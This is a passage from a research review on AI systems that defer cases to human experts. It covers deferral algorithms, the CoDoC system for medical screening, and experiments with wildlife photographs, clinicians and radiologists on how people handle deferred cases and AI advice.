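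Verma and Nalisnick (2022) replaced the competing shares with a one-versus-all loss. Each output is trained on a separate yes-or-no question, such as "is this a cat?" or "will the person be right?", so the deferral output directly estimates the person's chance of being right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method and a later one by Cao and colleagues produced better-calibrated estimates of that chance.

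Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, to divide the cases well, a deferral rule has to be calibrated not just on average but finely enough to identify the particular cases where each party is better. This may be impossible when the person uses information that the system lacks. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of a certain type of scan, while a doctor is right on 95% when she has treated the patient before and on 55% when she hasn't. If half of the patients are her own but the system has no record of which, it can only compare its 80% with her 75% average, so it does best by keeping every scan. With that record, it could hand her the scans of her own patients and raise joint accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. More training data would not close this gap unless it recorded which doctor had treated each patient.

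Exact algorithms address a different weakness, that of minimizing a substitute for the number of errors instead of the number itself. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar, Lang and colleagues developed one for linear models, which include straight-line classifiers. It searches directly for the classifier and deferral rule that together make the fewest errors on the training cases. The search takes much more computation than ordinary training, which limits it to small problems.

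All of these methods need examples of the person's answers, which are expensive to collect. The person's mistakes are especially useful because they show where not to defer. In Mozannar and Sontag's analysis of how much data joint training needs, one term depends on the number of recorded human errors instead of the number of cases. A person who is wrong on 5% of 2,000 cases supplies only 100 errors.

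A designer who has only a small number of human answers can predict the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with 5,000 photographs that had human answers, sampled from the choices of real online workers, and 50,000 that didn't. They first trained a model to predict whether the person would be wrong, which is easier than predicting the person's answer, and applied it to the photographs without human answers. They then used their loss to train the system on all the photographs. The team reached 96.3% accuracy, with the AI answering 52% of the photographs. The person alone scored 95.2%, and a team using separate estimates scored 95.1%, so in this test separate estimates reduced the person's work but didn't improve on the person's accuracy.

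Another way to get more data is to pool answers from many people. Madras and colleagues suggest that this can work because different decision-makers tend to make similar errors. (A later section discusses adapting the rule to individuals.)

### CoDoC, a deferral rule for an existing diagnostic system

Hospitals usually can't retrain the diagnostic AI they buy. Regulators may have approved only a fixed version, and the manufacturer may not share the model or its training data. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and adds a small deferral rule whose only input is the AI's confidence score.

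To fit the rule, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed for each of the four combinations of diagnosis and clinical opinion. It uses these curves to calculate whether clinicians or the AI would do better at each score, and it defers cases in the score ranges where clinicians would do better. It also smooths the curves so that a few unusual cases don't determine where a range begins or ends. A plain search for the best cut-offs gave nearly identical results when the researchers had plenty of past cases, but CoDoC did better when they had few.

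The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Overall accuracy would be misleading in breast screening because cancer is rare. The main test set covered 25,856 women screened at two centres in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. A system that cleared every woman would be correct in 98.4% of cases but find no cancers.

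In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with this double reading, the first reader alone and the AI alone. The table gives the CoDoC settings they chose to improve specificity.

| UK breast screening | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
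| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it found about as many cancers as double reading alone, with a third of the readings. The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives (healthy women recalled for more tests), but the specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to 20%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. At another setting, CoDoC raised sensitivity to 71.0%, with a specificity of 95.1%.

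Dvijotham and colleagues also claim that CoDoC was more accurate than double reading when it deferred to only one reader, who would have just 15% of their usual workload. But its sensitivity in that setup was 3.2 points lower than that of double reading, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many false alarms one would accept to find those 13.

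In an American data set with a different diagnostic AI, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, while cutting their readings by 53%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so detecting one more or one fewer would change the sensitivity by about 3 points.

The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. Five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists had each judged who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The researchers used half of the cases to fit the rules and the other half to test them. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the AI systems without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but it did not improve on the two strongest.

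The researchers checked whether a better rule could have helped those two by fitting much more flexible rules directly to the test cases, which overstates how well the rules work. Even these rules barely improved on the AI alone. The AI's confidence did not indicate where the radiologists were better, so no rule based only on confidence could have made much difference. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

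A confidence score can still carry some information about patient characteristics that the deferral rule isn't given. In the UK data, the AI was much worse than the readers at clearing healthy women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of the mammograms from this age group, even though it had no access to the women's ages. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the team still did no better than the reader in this group.

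*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied the idea to judging the severity of liver scarring. Its system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

### Deferring fewer cases with better uncertainty estimates

In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) tried to reduce the number of cases a system has to defer. They trained 50 copies of a diagnostic network from different random starting points and measured how uncertain the copies were as a group. A second network, trained with a version of the Mozannar–Sontag loss, received the 50 outputs and the uncertainty measures and either gave a diagnosis or deferred.

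They compared methods by F1, a score that combines two kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

If 50 patients have a disease and the system flags 48 of them along with 2 healthy people, it has 48 true positives, 2 false positives and 2 false negatives. Its F1 is 96 / 100, or 0.96. F1 ignores healthy patients whom the system correctly clears, so a system can't get a high score on a rare disease by clearing everyone.

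| Diagnosis | F1 on the cases the AI kept | Deferral rate, ordinary learning to defer | Deferral rate, with uncertainty measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Heart attack | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |
| Any of a list of other serious conditions | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |

The reductions are large for the chest conditions, but the uncertainty measures may not be the only cause, because the new method also used 50 networks while ordinary learning to defer used one. For heart attacks, a simple cut-off on how evenly the 50 networks split their votes did almost as well as the new method. At an F1 of about 0.90, the cut-off deferred 51% of patients, compared with 49% for the new method. The cut-off failed on the chest X-rays because the 50 networks voted unanimously on every patient, so their votes could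 not be used to rank patients by uncertainty.

Methods with the same F1 can also differ greatly in sensitivity. Ordinary learning to defer caught only 42% of the patients with pneumothorax among the cases it kept, while the new method caught 85%. With a sensitivity of 42%, the usual F1 for the disease can't exceed 0.59, so the reported 0.84 was probably calculated with healthy patients as the positive class. This matters less for pleural effusion, where both methods had a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 94%.

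Liu and colleagues had no human diagnoses for individual cases, so they set the same penalty for deferring any patient. This makes their method closer to the older rejection learning, despite its name. They calculated F1 only on the cases the AI kept. They also reported a second score for all patients, which they calculated by assuming that doctors diagnose every deferred patient correctly.

The results don't include human answers, so they can't establish which method would make a team more accurate. Both methods had an accuracy of 96% on the pleural effusion cases they kept. If doctors were right on 90% of the deferred cases, joint accuracy would be 93.8% at the 36% deferral rate and 91.9% at the 69% rate. If doctors were right on 99%, the higher rate would give better joint accuracy, at 98.1% compared with 97.1%. The lower rate would save work in both examples.

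### What tests on past records assume

The human answers in this section's tests, where there are any, come from simulations or from records that people made without the AI. Researchers score a deferral rule by combining the AI's answers on the cases it keeps with the person's recorded answers on the rest, as Farzaneh and colleagues did with their X-rays. This is cheap and puts no patient at risk, and researchers can use the same records to score any number of rules. But it assumes that people would give the same answers if they received only the deferred cases and knew that an AI had handled the others.

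That assumption could be wrong, because people may judge cases differently when they see only the deferred ones. A radiologist who reads every mammogram sees mostly normal ones, with about 16 cancers per 1,000 women in the UK test set. One who reads only deferred mammograms would see a different mixture, and might change how readily she recalls a woman for tests. She might also read more carefully because she has fewer cases and knows that the AI was unsure about them. Over time, she might lose practice with ordinary cases. The next section covers experiments that test whether people's behaviour changes.

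Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They assumed that clinicians and the AI read each case independently, and they call for prospective studies, which follow new cases as people work with the system. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical when it announced the published version of CoDoC.

### Breast-screening studies with radiologists at work

The PRAIM study in Germany and the MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in working breast-screening programmes, so their results include any changes in how radiologists behaved. In both studies, screening with AI found more cancers without a marked rise in the number of women recalled for further tests. MASAI, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, also measured the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. In that trial, AI-supported screening reduced the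 number of readings by more than two-fifths.

Neither study tested deferral in the strict sense, because radiologists still read every mammogram. In PRAIM, the software labelled some mammograms as normal before radiologists read them. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, it prompted them to look again. The software advised, and the radiologists made the decisions. Radiologists in PRAIM also chose whether to use the AI, so the study's comparison is less reliable than a randomised one.

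MASAI used the AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram, and the radiologists could see the score. Raghu and colleagues similarly moved doctors' readings to the cases that needed them most, but in MASAI every mammogram had at least one human reading. CoDoC would leave most mammograms to the AI alone. Neither MASAI nor CoDoC measured how many cancers screening would miss if no radiologist read those mammograms.

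## How people perform on the cases handed to them

In two experiments, people decided deferred cases differently when they knew an AI had deferred them, contrary to the assumption behind tests on past records. Lay people who judged wildlife photographs were right more often, but clinicians who treated patients with respiratory failure were more likely to leave out a treatment the patient needed.

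To measure how knowing that the AI deferred a case changes people's performance, a study has to show people the same cases with and without that information, because deferred cases are often harder for people anyway.

### Wildlife photographs with and without a deferral message

Before their experiment, Bondi and colleagues used labels that volunteers had already given to the Serengeti photographs to forecast how accurate a volunteer and an AI would be as a pair. On the photographs used to tune the system, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. A pair that always chose the right answer when either of them had it would have scored 99.4%. They expected the pair to beat both the AI alone and the volunteers alone if the AI deferred 1% of the photographs.

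They then recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge 80 deferred photographs. The participants read about camera traps, learned that an AI would assist them and sometimes defer, and practised on 10 examples, one of which the AI got wrong. In the main task, 20 of the photographs came with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The researchers shuffled the photographs among these four conditions in several ways, so that the hardest ones would not all fall in the same condition.

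| Participants' accuracy | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not announced | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral announced | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The right-hand column follows from averages that Bondi and colleagues published.)

Participants did best when they were told that the AI had deferred the case but were not shown its prediction. They scored 3.5 points higher than when they saw neither message, a statistically significant gain. Showing the prediction lowered scores by about 2 points without the deferral message and 3 points with it. The average loss is statistically significant, but the difference between the two losses could be due to chance.

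Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the announcement as a sign that a photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They recommend collecting timing data to check this. Participants may also have relaxed when they saw no announcement. Nobody told them that the AI had deferred all 80 photographs, so they may have assumed that it was confident about the unmarked ones. The 58.4% comes from people who knew about the AI and saw its messages on other photographs, so they might have scored differently if they had never heard of it.

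Because the system defers so few photographs, the wording barely affects joint accuracy. It adds about 0.035 points, or roughly 45 correct answers in 150,000.

### Why showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy

By design, the AI was wrong on half of the 80 photographs. On that half, participants who saw only the AI's prediction were 41.9% accurate, worse than guessing. Accuracy there averaged 50.6% in the other three conditions. Compared with seeing no message, seeing only the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points where the AI was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points where it was right.

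Bondi and colleagues propose that wrong predictions had more effect because more people would otherwise have disagreed with them. A prediction can change only the answers of people who would have answered differently without it. Photographs that were difficult for the AI tended to be difficult for people too. About 66% of participants' unprompted answers agreed with the AI where it was right, leaving only a third to change, compared with about half where it was wrong.

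This is enough to account for the result, even if people resist wrong predictions as often as right ones. Suppose seeing the prediction changes one in six of the answers that would otherwise have disagreed with it, whether or not the prediction is right. Accuracy then rises by about 5.6 points where the AI is right and falls by about 8.4 points where it is wrong, which is close to the observed changes.

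The researchers also found that people agreed with the AI more often when they could see its prediction, by 11.6 percentage points when they were unsure of their own answer and 4.5 points when they were confident. Deferred cases are likely to leave people unsure, so seeing the AI's prediction will probably influence them more on those cases than on ordinary ones.

Whether showing the prediction does harm overall depends on how often the AI is right about the cases it defers. The gains and losses above balance when it is right on 63% of them. It was right on 50% of the deferred cases in the experiment and 57.7% of all the photographs the system deferred. At 57.7%, showing the prediction alone would have lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. A designer whose AI is right on 75% of its deferred cases might do better to show the prediction, if people respond to it in the same way.

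Bondi and colleagues don't expect their findings to hold for every data set or every kind of user. They gave the same survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs, which is too few to say much about experts in general. Announcing the deferral helped both experts, but combining the announcement with the prediction affected them differently than it had the lay participants.

### An experiment that hid the handover

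Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats. Their AI used Raghu and colleagues' method to choose which photographs to hand over. One group knew that the AI had passed photographs on to them. A second group received photographs from the same deferred set without being told where they came from, and a third received photographs drawn at random from the whole test set.

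People who knew about the handover were right on 84.5% of the photographs, compared with 83.7% for those who did not. This difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference is uncertain by around 4 points either way, so a gain like the one in the wildlife experiment remains possible. That experiment was better at detecting small effects because each participant saw all four kinds of message.

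The group with randomly drawn photographs scored 67.1%. Hemmer and colleagues measured self-efficacy, or people's confidence that they can do the task, after the task and attribute part of the other groups' higher scores to it. But the AI had picked out photographs that people were likely to get right, and easier photographs could raise both accuracy and confidence. The comparison with the random group therefore can't show that receiving deferred cases makes people perform better.

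The study shows how much the deferral rule affects the difficulty of the person's work. The AI would have been right on only 60% of the deferred photographs, so handing them over was worthwhile. The researchers calculated a joint accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone and 67.1% for people alone. A designer who used the 67.1% to forecast the pair's accuracy would have underestimated it, whereas the usual mistake is to overestimate it.

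### Clinicians told that "the model defers to you"

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied how clinicians treat acute respiratory failure when an AI answers some questions about a patient and defers on others. The condition leaves patients short of breath and often has more than one cause. The possible causes in the study were pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid); and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease treated with steroids. A patient could have any combination of these, or none.

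The 259 clinicians worked in nine US states, and nearly all practised hospital medicine. Each read nine written cases, drawn from a set of 45 based on real patients. The cases included a chest X-ray, laboratory results and other details. The clinicians rated how likely each possible cause was and chose treatments. They did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to use a version that sometimes deferred.

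The AI gave each of the three causes a score from 0 to 100. When it deferred on one, the clinician saw "the model defers to you" instead of that score, while the other scores stayed on the screen. Clinicians in the deferral group had to tick the correct meaning of this message before starting the AI cases, which was that the AI might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition and that they should judge for themselves.

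The system withheld 28 of the 135 possible predictions. The AI was right on about 10% of those 28 and 91% of the rest. The table covers decisions about the 28.

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
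| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases that clinicians missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Absent diseases that clinicians diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

(The rates of missed and unneeded treatments are shares of the cases that did and did not need treatment. Jabbour and colleagues estimated each row separately, so the rows do not combine exactly.)

Showing clinicians the AI's wrong predictions reduced their treatment accuracy by 12 points, and deferring instead recovered 5 of them. The recovery came entirely from clinicians giving fewer unneeded treatments, which fell back to about their original rate. They missed needed treatments as often when the AI deferred as when it gave them a wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one, so an accuracy figure that counts the two errors equally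 can obscure a change that matters to patients.

The evidence that deferral changes behaviour is less certain than these percentages may make it seem. The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy, from 62% to 55%, and the rise in missed diagnoses were not. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had registered as their main outcome before collecting data, was within one percentage point of the no-AI baseline in the deferral group.

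Clinicians always did the baseline cases, without AI, first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison with later cases. Tiredness alone is an unlikely explanation, because the same clinicians made better decisions in the later cases when the AI's predictions were good. On the 107 predictions that both groups saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw everything and 83% in the deferral group. Both increases are significant, though clinicians still fell short of the AI's 91%.

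Weighting the two sets of predictions by size puts joint accuracy across all treatment decisions at roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. The AI alone would be right on about 74%. Tests on past records assume that clinicians decide the deferred conditions as well as they do without AI. If they had, joint accuracy with deferral would have been about 79%. On these estimates, the change in their behaviour lowered joint accuracy by about 1.5 points, a quarter of the expected gain over clinicians working alone.

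A real deferral system would probably help less, because it could not choose its cases so well. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to find the AI's mistakes, withheld all of them, and also withheld a few correct predictions to make the selection imperfect. This let them study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the deferral rule. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and withhold many more correct ones, as the wildlife system did.

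Written cases are also an imperfect substitute for patients. The clinicians completed the survey online for a $50 gift card, typically in about 20 minutes, and no one's health depended on their answers. On a ward, they might think harder when the AI gives no prediction, or have less time to think.

### Training and experience with decision-support tools

Jabbour and colleagues also compared groups of clinicians, but they describe these comparisons as exploratory and did not test them for statistical significance, because the groups were too small. "Advanced practice" in the table means physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose medical training is shorter than that of physicians.

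| | Correct treatment decisions: no AI | Prediction shown | AI defers | Missed treatments: no AI | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 43% |
| Advanced practice (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 41% |
| Had used decision-support tools (78) | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 37% |
| Had not used them (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% |

Wrong predictions hurt advanced practice clinicians more than physicians, and deferral helped the advanced practice clinicians more. Missed treatments rose by about as much in both groups, so longer medical training does not seem to protect against this.

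Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians on deferred cases. Among clinicians who had used such tools in their practice, accuracy returned fully to its baseline when the AI deferred, and missed treatments rose by only 2 points. Among those who had not, missed treatments rose by 13 points. The experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference. Being a physician is an unlikely explanation, since physicians as a whole recovered only 2 of the 10 points they had lost. The survey question asked about decision-support tools in general, so a clinician could have answered yes without ever seeing an AI defer.

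### Extra effort, misread messages and visible predictions

If a deferral message makes people try harder, they should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. This fits the gain in the wildlife experiment, but not the clinicians' results. Clinicians rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, versus 1.17 without AI), so the message may have had the effect that Bondi and colleagues suspected without improving their decisions. There is also little sign of extra work. The deferral group took a median of 20 minutes on the whole survey, compared with 19 for the group that saw every prediction, and some of that difference could be time spent on the question about what deferral meant.

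Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the AI had found no disease, which would make them less willing to diagnose the disease whether or not the patient had it. Their diagnoses fit this explanation. Compared with working without AI, the share of present diseases they missed rose by 7 percentage points and the share of absent diseases they wrongly diagnosed fell by 7, leaving accuracy almost unchanged. The treatment decisions fit less well, because missed treatments rose while unneeded treatments stayed about the same.

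The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral was not a negative finding, but they may have forgotten this while reading a case. Misreading deferrals as negative findings would also explain why clinicians who had used decision-support tools were less affected, if they better understood what such tools leave out.

Research on older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms shows that people easily treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 film readers who saw the software's output with 19 who read the same 60 sets of mammograms without it. The readers with the software found a smaller share of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. The researchers had deliberately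 included many such cancers, so the result does not mean that the software would do harm in ordinary screening.

In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 people without medical expertise searched mammograms for cancers that the researchers had added to some of the images. The software recommended recalling the patient for 20 of the 30 cancers and for 90 of the 270 normal images. Images without a recall recommendation carried no message in two of the four experiments and an explicit message that cancer was absent or unlikely in the other two. Participants missed more cancers when the software had not recommended recall, and the explicit messages widened this gap.

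Participants seem to have treated the absence of a flag as weak evidence that an image showed no cancer, although one experiment with no message on unflagged images found the reverse pattern, which the researchers could not explain. Participants had some reason to trust a missing flag, since only 10 of the 190 unflagged images contained a cancer, compared with 20 of the 110 flagged ones. A deferral gives no such reassurance, but clinicians used to software that warns them about disease may still treat a missing prediction as reassuring.

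The predictions that remain on the screen may also influence the clinician's judgment. If the AI defers on pneumonia but shows that heart failure is likely, the clinician may think of heart failure more readily and accept it as a sufficient explanation for the patient's breathlessness. Jabbour and colleagues link this to availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it is easier to recall. Something similar may happen when people search an image. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a mark on a mammogram can draw attention to one area and reduce the search elsewhere.

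If this explanation is right, clinicians should have missed more pneumonia when the AI displayed a high score for another disease than when all the displayed scores were low. If they missed just as much either way, misreading the message would be the better explanation. Jabbour and colleagues do not report this comparison, and their results are compatible with both explanations being true.

### Why the two experiments point in different directions

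In the wildlife experiment, participants answered one question about each photograph, so those who saw only the deferral message had no other AI output to consider. The clinicians answered three questions about each patient and usually saw predictions for one or two of them. Those predictions could have distracted them from the remaining questions, or led them to read a missing score as a low one. Jabbour and colleagues consider this the important difference and argue that results from single-question tasks do not apply directly to tasks with several questions.

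The participants also differed. Lay people who have practised on 10 photographs have no settled way of looking for a gazelle on the horizon, so a warning that a photograph is difficult may make them look more carefully. Clinicians already have routines for examining a breathless patient and may gain less from such a warning. They may also be used to software that alerts them when something is wrong. But the two Serengeti experts improved when they learned of the deferral, which is weak evidence that expertise isn't the whole explanation.

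Neither experiment varied the number of questions per case or compared large groups of lay people and experts on the same task, so the results cannot separate these causes. A direct test would have clinicians assess the same patients twice, once for pneumonia alone and once for all three diseases, with the AI deferring on pneumonia both times.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it appears. Bondi and colleagues report accuracy but do not say whether participants became more or less ready to report an animal. Jabbour and colleagues found a clear change in one kind of treatment error, but no significant change in overall accuracy compared with working without AI. Both results are consistent with a deferral message having a modest effect on accuracy and a larger one on which mistakes people make.

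### Wording the handover

When each case raises a single question, the evidence favours telling people that the AI has deferred. This helped in the wildlife experiment and did no detectable harm when Hemmer and colleagues tried it. Whether to add the AI's prediction depends on how often it is right about deferred cases, and a system that defers mainly on cases it gets wrong should usually leave the prediction out. (A later section covers messages that give people probabilities on the cases they receive.)

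When a case raises several questions, the message should make clear that the AI has neither found nor ruled out the condition. "The model defers to you" is accurate, but it leaves the clinician to work out what has happened. "The AI has not assessed pneumonia, which may or may not be present" would be harder to mistake for a negative result. A designer could also make the message look different from a low score. Both ideas are reasonable guesses based on the errors clinicians made, because Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that formal training could help by reminding clinicians to consider the deferred conditions when they diagnose and treat.

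Even with clearer wording, the visible predictions could still draw attention away from a deferred condition. One remedy would be to have the clinician judge that condition before seeing the AI's scores for the others. Radiologists already use mammography software in a similar order, reading the image alone before turning on the software and looking again. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which people found more cancers this way than when they saw the software's marks from the start. Nobody has shown that the same order would reduce missed treatments after a deferral, and it would take clinicians more time.

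## How people treat the answers the AI does give

In the advisory set-up, joint accuracy also depends on what people do with the answers the AI gives. Deferral removes many of the wrong answers, but the AI gave the remaining ones with confidence. A person who has seen it defer hard cases may assume that its answers to the rest need little checking.

### Counting the errors that survive

The 100-case example from the first section puts a limit on how much damage this can do. If the AI answers every case, it gets 20 wrong. If it defers the 40 cases it is unsure of, it gets 4.8 of the other 60 wrong, and the person gets 12 of the 40 wrong. Let c₁ be the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person catches when it always answers, and c₂ the share they catch when it sometimes defers. The number of errors that survive is

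AI answers every case: 20(1 − c₁)

AI defers 40 cases: 4.8(1 − c₂) + 12

At worst, people stop checking the AI's answers when it defers uncertain cases, so c₂ is 0 and 16.8 errors remain. Deferral still leaves fewer errors if c₁, the share of wrong answers people catch without deferral, is below 16%. If people catch the same share with or without deferral, it leaves fewer errors when that share is below 21%. Ending all checking therefore lowers the break-even point by only 5 percentage points, because deferral leaves so few wrong answers to catch.

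If a person caught half of the AI's wrong answers, the team would make fewer errors with an AI that always answers, 10 instead of 14.4. But both formulas leave out the right answers that people wrongly reject. This favours the AI that always answers, because the 12 errors on deferred cases already include every mistake the person makes there, while 20(1 − c₁) includes no errors from checking the AI's 80 right answers. The table adds the missing errors, assuming the person treats the AI's answers the same way in both columns.

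| How the person treats the AI's answers | Errors if the AI answers all 100 | Errors if the AI defers 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| Catches half of the wrong ones, rejects no right ones | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Catches half of the wrong ones, rejects a tenth of the right ones | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| Catches half of the wrong ones, rejects a fifth of the right ones | 26.0 | 25.4 |

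In the right-hand column, accepting every answer beats the checking in the last two rows. The deferring AI gives 11.5 right answers for every wrong one, so checking is worthwhile only if the person is at least 11.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With an AI that answers everything, they need to be only 4 times as likely. Someone who checks less after seeing the AI defer may therefore be acting sensibly, unless they were already very good at rejecting wrong answers and keeping right ones.

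### Which party is stronger

Most experiments on AI advice measure the net effect of people correcting the AI's errors and replacing its right answers with wrong ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

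On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two parties alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. The pairs beat both parties by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the review varied the task but kept the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. When they identified birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

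This explanation has less support within a single task. A later analysis of the radiology experiment described below found that neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their baseline performance predicted how much the AI helped them.

This pattern could be a problem for advisory systems that defer, because a good deferral rule leaves the AI with the cases where it is stronger than the person. In the worked example, the AI is right on 92% of the cases it keeps, and the person would be right on 85% of them. If the pattern across experiments also holds for groups of cases within one task, having a person review the AI's answers on the cases it keeps will tend to make those answers less accurate than the AI's alone.

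In the 2024 review, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval of −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to support a conclusion.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, is an automated version of the review that covers only generative AI. Its AI agents found 420 eligible papers and extracted 1,955 results. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Results were better where people and the AI handled different sub-tasks, but this is a looser arrangement than deferring whole cases, and the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

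Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI working alone, so most of these experiments could not have shown whether a person and an AI together did worse than the AI alone. The pooled results also combine measures of accuracy, speed and creative quality. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

### Radiologists with confident and uncertain predictions

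An average over a whole task can hide opposite effects on different cases. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first published as a working paper in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predicted probability for each condition. The researchers also varied whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They measured accuracy as agreement with the combined view of five experienced chest radiologists.

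The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, which shows that radiologists could use information the AI lacked.

Average accuracy was flat because gains on some cases cancelled losses on others. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

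Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explain this. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. The first error alone would only waste some of the AI's help, but the second can do harm through double counting, as described earlier.

These errors seem to have opposite effects, but they can occur together. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist and an AI each estimate a 30% chance from the same faint shadow. The radiologist should stay at 30%. If she treats the AI's report as new evidence, the rules of probability give 62%. If she also gives that evidence only half its proper weight, she arrives at 46%, which is still too high even though she has underweighted the AI.

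Other experiments have also found that people underweight AI recommendations. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, reports this in its own experiment and in the radiologists' data. Interviewed by Krass for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring describes fact-checkers who sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure. When the AI is confident, people may therefore lose more accuracy by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones.

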